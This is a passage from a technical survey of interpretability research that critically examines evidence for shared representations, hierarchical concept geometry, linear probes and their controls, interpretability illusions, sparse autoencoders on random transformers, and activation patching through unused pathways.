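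The correlation between CKA and the language models' performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Gröger and colleagues say that the trend disappears, which slightly overstates the drop, but about half of the apparent relationship did come from width and depth.

They also used mutual nearest neighbours, which compares only local structure. For each input, this method finds the k nearest other inputs in each network and computes the fraction that appear in both lists, then averages over all inputs. With n inputs, two unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average, whatever their width. That is about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. A single extreme activation has little effect because it changes few neighbour lists. The correlation with performance stayed near 0.85 after the correction. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement, so the models increasingly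 agreed on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. They found the same pattern with video models, although only the larger ones showed the rise in shared neighbours. They found no evidence that the overall geometry converges, but their test could have missed it. Some of their models had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs, which can leave CKA little room to rise above chance. Repeating the test with many more captioned images than dimensions would lower the chance level and make any global convergence easier to detect.

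## Do related concepts really form right angles and simplices?

The causal inner product makes two concepts perpendicular if each can vary without the other. "Animal" and "mammal" don't meet that condition, since every mammal is an animal. But *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reports right angles for such nested concepts too, with the vector for "animal" perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". It also reports that the vectors for the members of a category, such as mammal, bird and fish, form a simplex.

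A simplex is the simplest shape with a given number of corners, such as a line segment for two, a triangle for three or a tetrahedron for four. Any k points form a simplex unless they fit into fewer than k − 1 dimensions, as three points on a line do.

The paper won first prize at a 2024 interpretability workshop, and Park and colleagues published it in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) builds on it by using both properties as design conditions for an image classifier. But critics found the same patterns in nonsense categories and untrained embeddings.

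### Why a model might use right angles

The argument concerns the last step of a language model, where the model scores each possible next token y by the inner product of the final activation and the token's unembedding vector. Let g(y) be the unembedding vector of y after whitening. Adding a vector ℓ to the activation, in matching coordinates, changes the log odds of token y₁ against token y₀ by ℓ·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

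A vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring dogs over eagles. So ℓ·g(y) must be the same for every animal word. It must also be the same for every other word, and a suitable choice of origin makes that second value zero. Park and colleagues then set the length of ℓ equal to the projection of the animal words onto its direction. The difference between the mammal and animal vectors favours mammals over other animals. The animal vector must not do this, so they conclude that

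ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

In other words, the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a perpendicular part that distinguishes mammals.

This theorem holds only if such vectors exist. It also defines a hierarchy purely by sets of words, so one concept is below another if all its words belong to the other. The words in a set need not have anything in common, so the theorem also covers invented hierarchies.

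### The evidence from Gemma and LLaMA-3

Park and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Gemma 2B, whose vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, each with an unembedding vector of 2,048 numbers. They whitened these vectors with the covariance of the whole vocabulary. They took their concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and kept the 593 noun and 364 verb concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

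They estimated each concept's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Let m be the average of the concept's whitened word vectors and C their covariance, which they estimated with a correction for small samples. Then

ℓ = (u·m) u, where u is the unit vector along C⁻¹m.

Multiplying by C⁻¹ favours directions in which the concept's words vary little, so ℓ gives them all nearly the same value.

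To check that these vectors exist, they fitted each one to 70 percent of the concept's words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where the fitted words average 1 by construction, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out words also scored close to 0. So for most WordNet concepts, the vector captures something the concept's words share.

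The cosine between the parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy. Verbs gave similar results, as did nouns in LLaMA-3 8B. The cosines were no longer close to 0 when the vectors were centred but not whitened.

They also reported that adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed those of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. This intervention is weaker evidence than it seems, because in any context the change equals an inner product between ℓ and a difference of unembedding vectors. The result therefore follows from the geometry, and they had fitted ℓ to the same words. Although the average change for mammal–reptile pairs was near zero, the standard deviation was 1.2, and for many pairs the odds changed by a factor of three or more.

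### The same pictures from nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code on categories that should not have shown the pattern. One set contained emotion words grouped under headings such as joy and sadness. Another had five "random" categories, each with about a hundred unrelated words, such as toaster, penguin and submarine. The two-dimensional plots showed the same apparent right angles as the plots of animals, and the random categories also formed simplices. Both patterns appeared even when the researchers replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with untrained random ones.

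Joy words clustered around zero on the sadness axis. This is consistent with the theory, which assigns zero to every word outside a category, including its opposites. The result particularly troubled them because they thought opposites should have negative values. It suggests that subtracting the sadness vector would not make a text joyful, which limits the vector's use for steering a model.

The plots look alike partly because of how the method fits the vectors. A reader commenting on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* pointed out that the animal vector is computed from a set of words that includes the mammals, so mammals must score highly on both axes. The original plots also used vectors fitted to all the words shown. With only a hundred words in 2,048 dimensions, LDA can fit even a category whose words have nothing in common. The search for crystals has the same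 weakness.

The simplices are even weaker evidence. A few random vectors in 2,048 dimensions almost always span as many dimensions as their number allows, so any handful of categories forms a simplex. Golechha and colleagues similarly argue that a random vector almost never falls inside the shape spanned by a few others, so each one becomes a corner. It would be more informative to test whether each category's words gather near its corner, using held-out words and comparisons with neighbouring categories.

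### What whitening does to a few points

Golechha and colleagues also argue mathematically that whitening creates the right angles. They start with the case where the vocabulary has no more tokens than the model has dimensions. The effect is easiest to see if we whiten a few points with their own covariance.

Take n points in d dimensions, with n no larger than d + 1, in general position, so that they form a simplex of some shape. Subtract their average and stack them as the rows of a matrix X. Its singular value decomposition is X = USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and S is diagonal with n − 1 positive entries. The covariance is XᵀX/n = V(S²/n)Vᵀ. Whitening divides the data by the standard deviation, S/√n, along each of these n − 1 directions:

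G = X · V(√n S⁻¹)Vᵀ = √n UVᵀ.

S has cancelled, and the inner products of the whitened points are GGᵀ = nUUᵀ. Because we centred X, every column of U adds up to zero. There are exactly n − 1 perpendicular directions with this property, so U contains all of them, and UUᵀ = I − J/n, where J is the matrix of ones. Therefore

GGᵀ = nI − J.

Every whitened point has squared length n − 1, and every pair has inner product −1. The squared distance between any two points is therefore 2(n − 1) + 2 = 2n, so the points form a regular simplex wherever they started. Whitening just the tokens "dog", "cat" and "Paris" puts them at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

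Any invented hierarchy on these points now has exact right angles. Golechha and colleagues use six letters as tokens, call a, b and c "bleggs", and make each of them its own kind of blegg. With plain averages, the blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3, and the difference between a and that vector is (2a − b − c)/3. The inner product of the two is proportional to 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. (Their proof treats the whitened tokens as exactly perpendicular, which isn't possible after centring, but the −1 terms cancel here and the conclusion holds.)

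This proof does not apply to a covariance computed over Gemma's whole vocabulary. With 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, U has far too few columns to span every vector whose entries sum to zero, so UUᵀ still depends on the original vectors. Golechha and colleagues accept this, but argue that the theorem should still hold approximately because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

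Whitening determines the typical cosine between tokens, as the atomic inner product does for atoms. If the whitened tokens have equal lengths, the same formula gives a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.022 for Gemma. But the vocabulary has about 33 billion pairs of tokens, and a category of 100 words contains fewer than 5,000 of them, so those words could all be close together without noticeably changing the overall figure. A whitened vocabulary can therefore still contain real categories, but measurement is needed to show whether it does.

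### Nested sets produce right angles by themselves

Park and colleagues added several baselines in a revised version. In one, they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moved far from 0. This is what we should expect, because the parent vector also appears, with a minus sign, in the difference. For two vectors of equal length with cosine ρ, the cosine between one of them and the difference is

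−√[(1 − ρ)/2].

Two unrelated vectors have ρ near 0, which gives −0.71. So the near-perpendicularity of random vectors can't explain a cosine of 0 by itself.

The baseline with shuffled unembeddings was more informative. Shuffling turns every WordNet concept into a nonsense category but keeps the nesting, so the words assigned to "mammal" are still a subset of those assigned to "animal". The cosine remained close to 0.

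This result follows from the parent and child sharing words. Suppose the whitened word vectors are perpendicular, each with squared length D. The average of the parent's N words then has squared length D/N. If the child consists of n of those words, the inner product of the two averages is n·D/(nN), which is also D/N. The difference between the averages is therefore perpendicular to the parent's average, whatever the words mean.

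To break the nesting, they drew a separate 70 percent sample of words for each concept. The cosine fell to about −0.2 with shuffled unembeddings but stayed close to 0 with the real ones. They concluded that the right angles reflect meaning.

The calculation above also explains the −0.2. A smaller sample makes the parent's average noisier and therefore longer. Its squared length rises to D/0.7N, while its expected inner product with the child stays at D/N. For a child with a third to a half of its parent's words, the cosine becomes −0.19 to −0.24. The split only reduced the overlap, since about 70 percent of the child's sampled words were still in the parent's sample. A stricter test would estimate parent and child from entirely separate words. Shuffled unembeddings should then give about −0.50 to −0.58, which would make the comparison with real words much clearer.

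### What survived

The held-out result survived the comparison with shuffled unembeddings and is the best evidence that the vectors depend on meaning. The similarity between siblings also survived. The vectors for mammal and bird are clearly similar with the real unembeddings but nearly perpendicular after shuffling. The right angles passed the 70 percent test, but this adds less evidence beyond the held-out result than it seems to.

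If the child categories together make up the parent, the parent's average vector is a weighted average of the children's. The inner products between the parent and the child-minus-parent differences must then average zero with the same weights, whatever the geometry. LDA also looks for a direction on which all the parent's words score the same, which gives every child the same projection. The method should therefore return a cosine near 0 whenever a category's words share a strong common component. The simplices still lack a comparable control.

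*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also found signs of hierarchy, using a method that doesn't depend on right angles. It fits a linear map from child concepts to their parents. Across four models, the map's accuracy was 0.74 to 0.84, but at most 0.018 when scored against randomly reassigned parents from the same domain and depth. This control directly tests the pairing of child and parent.

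*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) finds the parent–child right angle on average across a model's layers. It also reports a cosine of about −0.30 between the difference vectors from a parent to two of its children, and interprets this as a way of telling siblings apart. A similar value could arise if the parent's vector is the average of its k children's vectors. The difference vectors then add up to zero, and if they have equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs of them is −1/(k − 1), or −0.33 for four children.

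Language statistics may explain why the categories have common components. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from the observation that words close together in WordNet also occur near each other in text more often. They assumed that the co-occurrence of two words depends only on their distance in the hierarchy. Under this assumption, swapping two matching branches leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, so the leading principal components separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish.

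This order held in word2vec embeddings and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. The parent–child right angles also appeared in word2vec, so they need not come from a mechanism for handling hierarchies in language models.

Their fitted curve also suggests that the right angles hold for averages over many words, but not for individual words. On that curve, similarity falls by a factor of 3.4 with each step in the hierarchy, so the single words "bird" and "animal" have a cosine of about 0.29. The formula above then gives a cosine of −0.60 between "animal" and the difference, far from the 0 of a right angle.

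### A test on mathematical concepts

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) tests hierarchical orthogonality on mathematical structures such as groups, rings and fields, where definitions determine which concepts include which. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each structure. Gangloff recorded the activation at the last token of each text in two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, then applied Park and colleagues' estimator to 32 structures and 120 pairs, each matching a structure with a more general one.

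The theory predicts a cosine of 0 between a parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference. For true parents, the measured cosine was −0.67 to −0.68, almost the same as the −0.70 for random unrelated concepts.

Gangloff explains these values with the formula for vectors of equal length. By that formula, −0.67, −0.68 and −0.70 correspond to cosines of only about 0.10, 0.08 and 0.02 between parent and child. The estimated vectors for "field" and "ring" were thus nearly perpendicular, like those of unrelated concepts.

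The most likely reason is that the sets were not nested. In WordNet, every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal, but the texts about rings were written separately from those about fields, so the parent and child sets shared no texts. So the arithmetic that produces right angles even for nonsense words did not apply.

Whitening probably also removed some of the real similarity. With plain averages, texts about a structure scored 72 to 85 percent as high on its parent's vector as the parent's own texts did, where orthogonality requires 100 percent. Related structures share broad directions, such as the one separating algebra from geometry. The texts vary a lot along these directions, so whitening shrinks them to the same scale as directions that contain mostly noise. If the covariance came only from the texts about these 32 structures, it came from at most 2,880 texts, fewer than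 the smaller model's 3,584 dimensions. Whitening would then push all the texts towards being equally far apart, as in the proof above.

Even the plain averages reflected how close two structures were in the network of definitions, not whether one included the other. Texts about a structure scored no higher on a more general structure that includes it than on an unrelated structure equally far away. Simple word counts from the same texts gave the same result. The models did represent membership, since a probe could tell true statements from near misses, such as calling a non-commutative group abelian.

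The test does not refute the result for single words. Park and colleagues derived their theorem for the unembedding layer and warned that their whitening method works only there, whereas Gangloff applied the method to middle layers and whole texts. One could test how much the lack of nesting mattered by building each parent's collection from the pooled texts about its children. The cosine should then move close to 0, even if the texts were first shuffled among the structures.

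## Can a probe find a concept that the network does not use?

Gangloff's probe could distinguish true statements about mathematical structures from near misses, so the model's activations contain information about that difference. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. A probe is a separate classifier that the researcher trains, and it can detect information that the network doesn't use.

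A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate of an activation h, collected in a vector w, plus a constant b. It computes the probability that a property is present as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Training adjusts w and b until the probe gives high probabilities to the correct labels on the training activations. The researcher then measures how often the probe is right on new activations and compares this with how often guessing would be right.

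Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the second is positive for French text and negative for English. If the next layer multiplies that coordinate by zero, the language cannot affect the output. A probe with weights (0, 1) still identifies the language every time.

High accuracy may also have little to do with what the network learned. The property may be easy to predict from the raw input, the probe may learn the task by itself, or the property may correlate with something simpler, such as sentence length. The result may also be luck. With 100 test examples and two equally common labels, guessing scores 50 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher who tries 32 layers and reports the best score can expect about 60 percent from guessing alone, if the layers' errors are independent.

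### With few enough points, any labels fit

Take d + 1 activations in d dimensions and give each a label y of +1 or −1, in any way at all. A probe that separates them perfectly exists if we can solve

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i.

These are d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and b. They have exactly one solution, whatever the labels, as long as the points don't all fit into fewer than d dimensions. In a plane, for example, a straight line can separate three points under all eight labellings unless the points lie on one line. This fails with four points, because no line can separate the labels if one pair of opposite corners of a square has one label and the other pair has the other.

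The language model BERT-base has 768-dimensional activations, so a linear probe can fit any labels on 769 of them. By Thomas Cover's counting theorem, it can fit half of all possible labellings of 1,538 activations. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the corresponding numbers are 4,097 and 8,194.

A perfect score on the training activations is therefore no evidence in samples of this size. Testing on new activations solves the problem if the labels are pure noise, because accuracy then falls to chance. It doesn't help if the training and test sets share something the probe can memorise, such as words.

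### Sentiment in an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a small experiment on a BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over tokens, which gave one vector per sentence at each layer. They then correlated each layer's principal components with whether the review was positive, and several passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A simple probe on the same activations also classified held-out sentences better than chance.

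The correlations come from the same mistake as the salmon's apparent brain activity, which is running many tests without correcting for their number. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is enough to be statistically significant, and about one test in twenty reaches significance by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 1,000 tests a correlation would need to reach about 0.23. The researchers left out the correction on purpose, and they don't expect these correlations to remain significant after it.

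They describe the whole experiment as the easy case, which a correction removes. That seems right for the correlations but doubtful for the probe, because an untrained network carries information about sentiment. It gives each word its own fixed random vector. Suppose these vectors have length 1 in 768 dimensions, and we add up the vectors of a 20-word sentence. The inner product of the sum with the vector for "terrible" is about 1 if the word occurs once and about 0 if it doesn't, give or take 0.16. A probe can therefore count positive and negative words. The random layers distort the vectors but leave much of this information in place, so more data would only make the probe's success more certain.

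Such a result should be compared with results from untrained networks, and the paper's appendix gives a test for this. If b of B randomised networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1). With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099.

The researchers applied the test to three tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each:

- **Sentiment, BERT, 1,000 sentences.** Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin. No layer differed significantly from the randomised models, although the gap grew in later layers.
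- **Parts of speech, BERT, 500 sentences.** Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, and only those layers beat the randomised models.
- **Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160M.** Here the randomised networks kept the trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in the coordinates. After the random layers, the figure was still about 38 percent. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the end they were about 25 standard deviations above the randomised networks.

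The sentiment result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Averaging over tokens favours word counting, which a random network already does well, and a task that depends on word order might reveal a difference between BERT and the random network. As with the lobes of sparse autoencoder features, the 25 standard deviations for places measure how certain the difference is. The difference is modest compared with what the embeddings already held.

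In other cases training makes a large difference. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports probes for 164 pairs of contrasting concepts in a model's residual stream. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 0.50. Median accuracy was 0.653 on the untrained network and at least 0.998 on trained checkpoints. For the 31 pairs probed in a layer's hidden units, the untrained median was as high as 0.802. A researcher who compared only with shuffled labels would have credited training with all of the accuracy above 0.50.

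In the same results, 145 to 148 of the 164 probes had an accuracy of 0.99 or above at each trained checkpoint, so accuracy could not show which layer or checkpoint represented a concept best.

### Hewitt and Liang's control tasks

Probing an untrained network shows how much the probe can get from the input, but not how much it learned by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure the latter for part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as one of 45 types, such as singular noun or adjective.

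The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Most words in the test text also occur in the training text, so memorising works on new sentences too. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

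They tested this on ELMo with a linear probe and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can learn nonlinear rules. The table shows accuracies in percent.

| Probe and activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
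| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real tags but more than 21 on the random ones, so it used its extra capacity mostly to memorise. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, it scored 93.0 on the random version and 92.3 on the real one. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

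A part-of-speech probe is hardly more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang argue that the second layer still represents parts of speech, because words are harder to identify from it and the probe must therefore use something other than word identity. The argument is plausible but indirect, since we can't infer from a low score on random tags what the probe used to predict the real ones.

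Low selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) presents a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had ranked it as the least prone to learning the task by itself. Accuracy on random tags depends partly on how easily a probe can identify the word from the activations, which is a property of the model as well as of the probe.

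A network computes every activation from its input, so a powerful enough probe can recover any property that the input determines, provided the layer has preserved the necessary information. *Excess Separability* (2026) credits this point to two papers from 2020, by Voita and Titov and by Pimentel and others. Voita and Titov proposed measuring how briefly the labels can be described given the activations, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of data or many parameters. But restricting the probe to be linear can make it miss a property that the layer encodes nonlinearly.

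### Controls in use now

Linear probes are now the default, and control tasks remain standard advice. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents selectivity as the way to check a probe, but it describes the control as assigning random labels to inputs. It omits that the random labels in Hewitt and Liang's version follow a rule that carries over to the test set, which is why the control works. If every example gets its own random label, even a probe with a huge capacity for memorising scores at chance on new examples, so the control doesn't reveal that capacity.

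The best recent controls adapt this idea to the shortcuts in each dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will correct a wrong direct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives every position its own random label, which measures how well the probe can exploit position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, all 50 of the main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

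*Learning to Read Out* (2026) controls for correlated properties when probing for WordNet categories. It trains one probe only on superficial facts about each token, such as its frequency, its length and whether it begins with a space. It also replaces each category with random tokens matched on these facts, and shuffles labels only among matched tokens. It repeats each of these two random controls 20 times, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and a category must beat all 20 repetitions to pass at 0.05.

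*Excess Separability* applies similar reasoning to testing whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. Seen and unseen questions may also differ in wording, so the paper requires comparison with the best classifier that uses only such surface differences. A model may also become better or worse at supporting memorisation as it trains, which would change the control score, so *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reruns the control task at every checkpoint and subtracts its score.

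Controls can sometimes rule out luck and memorisation as explanations for a probe's high score. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a running count is odd or even) scored at least 0.9997, while probes trained on labels shuffled between sequences scored between 0.498 and 0.502. But the network might still not use this information, and only an intervention can test that.

### The same neuron, three meanings

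Researchers also interpret neurons and directions without a probe, by collecting the texts that produce the highest values and looking for what these have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that the interpretation can depend on which texts researchers search.

The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer asked about the meaning of songs when they came from Quora questions. In Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each set looked coherent, so a researcher with only one of the datasets would probably have accepted its pattern as the concept the neuron represents.

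Bolukbasi and colleagues then ran a blind test on four datasets totaling 624,712 sentences. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how they had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets that most activated a neuron and 14 percent of random sets. The figure was 82 percent for sets that most activated a random direction, even though there is no reason to expect such a direction to mean anything. The average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

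Choosing extreme examples can make an arbitrary direction seem to represent a concept, because sentences with similar meanings have similar activations. If a dataset consists of 20,000 tight groups of ten sentences, each group on its own theme, then whichever direction we choose, some group lies farthest along it and supplies all of the top ten examples. The direction seems to represent that group's theme, but the group only happened to be at the edge of this dataset. In another dataset, a different group would be at the edge, so the same direction would seem to represent a different theme.

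Real data are less tidy, but Bolukbasi and colleagues found both ingredients in them. A linear classifier could tell from the activations which dataset a sentence came from, so the datasets occupy different regions. Their UMAP map also shows separate islands, but this is weaker evidence. Where annotators had seen a pattern, the similarity among the top sentences was closer to that among close neighbours. The score for this was 0.026 on a scale that runs to 1, compared with 0.010 where annotators saw no pattern. The difference is significant, but both scores are very low, so it doesn't establish their claim that the patterns come "primarily" from local geometry.

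A few unusual sentences also appear repeatedly. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most distant 1 percent of Quora sentences filled 48 percent of the top places. Even removing the most distant 10 percent did not eliminate the illusion.

Looking at the whole range of activation is a better test than looking only at the top examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted the words in each band. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23 to 30 percent of neuron–word pairs. This held in all four datasets for 1.9 percent of pairs. Chance would produce 1.7 percent in one dataset and almost none in all four. Some directions therefore have a consistent meaning, but far fewer than the top examples suggest.

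*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) addresses the problem by checking that each neuron's top examples come from at least two parts of a varied collection of text. That helps, but the examples are still extreme, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to read, so researchers automate the same procedure. One language model receives texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation. In a test called fuzzing, a language model then receives the explanation and new texts with some tokens marked, and predicts whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect agreement.

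Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether automated interpretability scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and sampled 100 features from each. They compared each trained model with versions that had its original random weights, new random weights of the same scale, or the trained embeddings with all other weights randomized. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token occurred.

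In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest, the random networks scored noticeably lower. Scores varied widely between features within the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model. A feature for the word "black" in layer 4 scored 0.993, and one in layer 28, whose explanation was only "nouns for general concepts", scored 0.625.

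The control shows that the random networks inherit structure from their input. They have learned nothing, but they still give each token a consistent vector, and fresh noise destroys that consistency. Many of their features are active on a single token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "Stark", which makes them very easy to explain. Random weights needn't destroy sparse structure in the input. If an input is a sum of a few vectors from a dictionary D, so that x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The dictionary changes, but z is as sparse as before. In toy experiments, random layers even made some inputs look sparser than they were.

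Heap and colleagues used the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens to help distinguish trained networks from random ones. If pₜ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t, the entropy −Σ pₜ log pₜ is zero for a feature that responds to one token and grows as it responds to more. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but tended to stay low in random ones. It did not separate the trained network from the noise control, which also had high entropy. Only the trained network had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their explanations. The calculation uses each feature's top examples, so it could miss what the feature does at ordinary levels of activation.

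Replies mostly accepted the result but disputed what it meant for sparse autoencoders. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, several interpretability researchers thought the results were valid but partly due to the scoring method. Heap and colleagues note that the scores did distinguish trained from random networks in Anthropic's earlier work on one-layer transformers.

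Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current title is about the metrics, and they state in the text that autoencoders may still find learned features in trained networks. This narrower claim is the one their evidence supports.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, one popular type of autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 features, while another type, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 percent. All four types explained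 71 percent of the variance, so that measure did not distinguish them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, similarly found that accurate reconstruction with few active features does not reliably predict good results on other tasks.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 versus 0.72 when single features served as probes, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on a test of targeted edits. The results suggest that scores on these tests depend little on whether an autoencoder has found the right features. They don't suggest that the activations lack structure, since the underlying networks were trained.

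One of these baselines is only partly random. It lets each feature vector move during training as long as its cosine with its initial direction stays at 0.8 or above. The vector can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the initial one, and in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions nearly every direction is close to perpendicular. Much of this baseline's performance could come from learning, so the version that keeps the vectors fixed is the fairer comparison.

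## Does a successful intervention prove that the structure is real?

To test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds, researchers change the activation while the network runs and see whether the output changes. A change in the output shows that the altered activation can affect it, but the network may normally produce that output in a different way.

### Steering, ablation and patching

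In steering, a researcher picks a direction v, for example one for politeness, and replaces the activation h at one layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The later layers then run as usual. If the model's text becomes more polite, moving the activation along v is enough to increase politeness, which a correlation could not show.

Ablation removes a vector's component along a chosen direction. If the direction v has length 1, ablating it from the vector h leaves h − (v·h)v. If the model then stops being polite, its politeness depended on that component, unless the removal damaged the model in general.

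Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores an activation, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the copied activation carried enough information to determine the city. To narrow this down, researchers can patch along a single direction v of length 1. The activation h_B then becomes

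h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v,

which has the first run's value along v and keeps its own values in all perpendicular directions.

Successful steering doesn't show which direction the model itself uses. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well.

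### A patch through an unused pathway

Patching along a direction can succeed even if the network never uses that direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, it computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second.

The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

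Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and we patch from a run with input 5, where they are (5, 0, 5):

- Patching the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should.
- Patching the first value gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.
- Patching the second value changes nothing, because it is zero in both runs.
- Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

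The last patch works as well as the first, although it doesn't change the value that normally carries the signal. The disconnected value supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the dormant value turns that difference into a change in the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a store, then John gives something to someone, and the model has to name that person. The model correctly picks Mary, the name that has occurred only once. Earlier work had found that the feed-forward network (MLP) in layer 8 contributes little to this task. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected from its output.

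They searched for directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output as intended when patched. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name on new sentences. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

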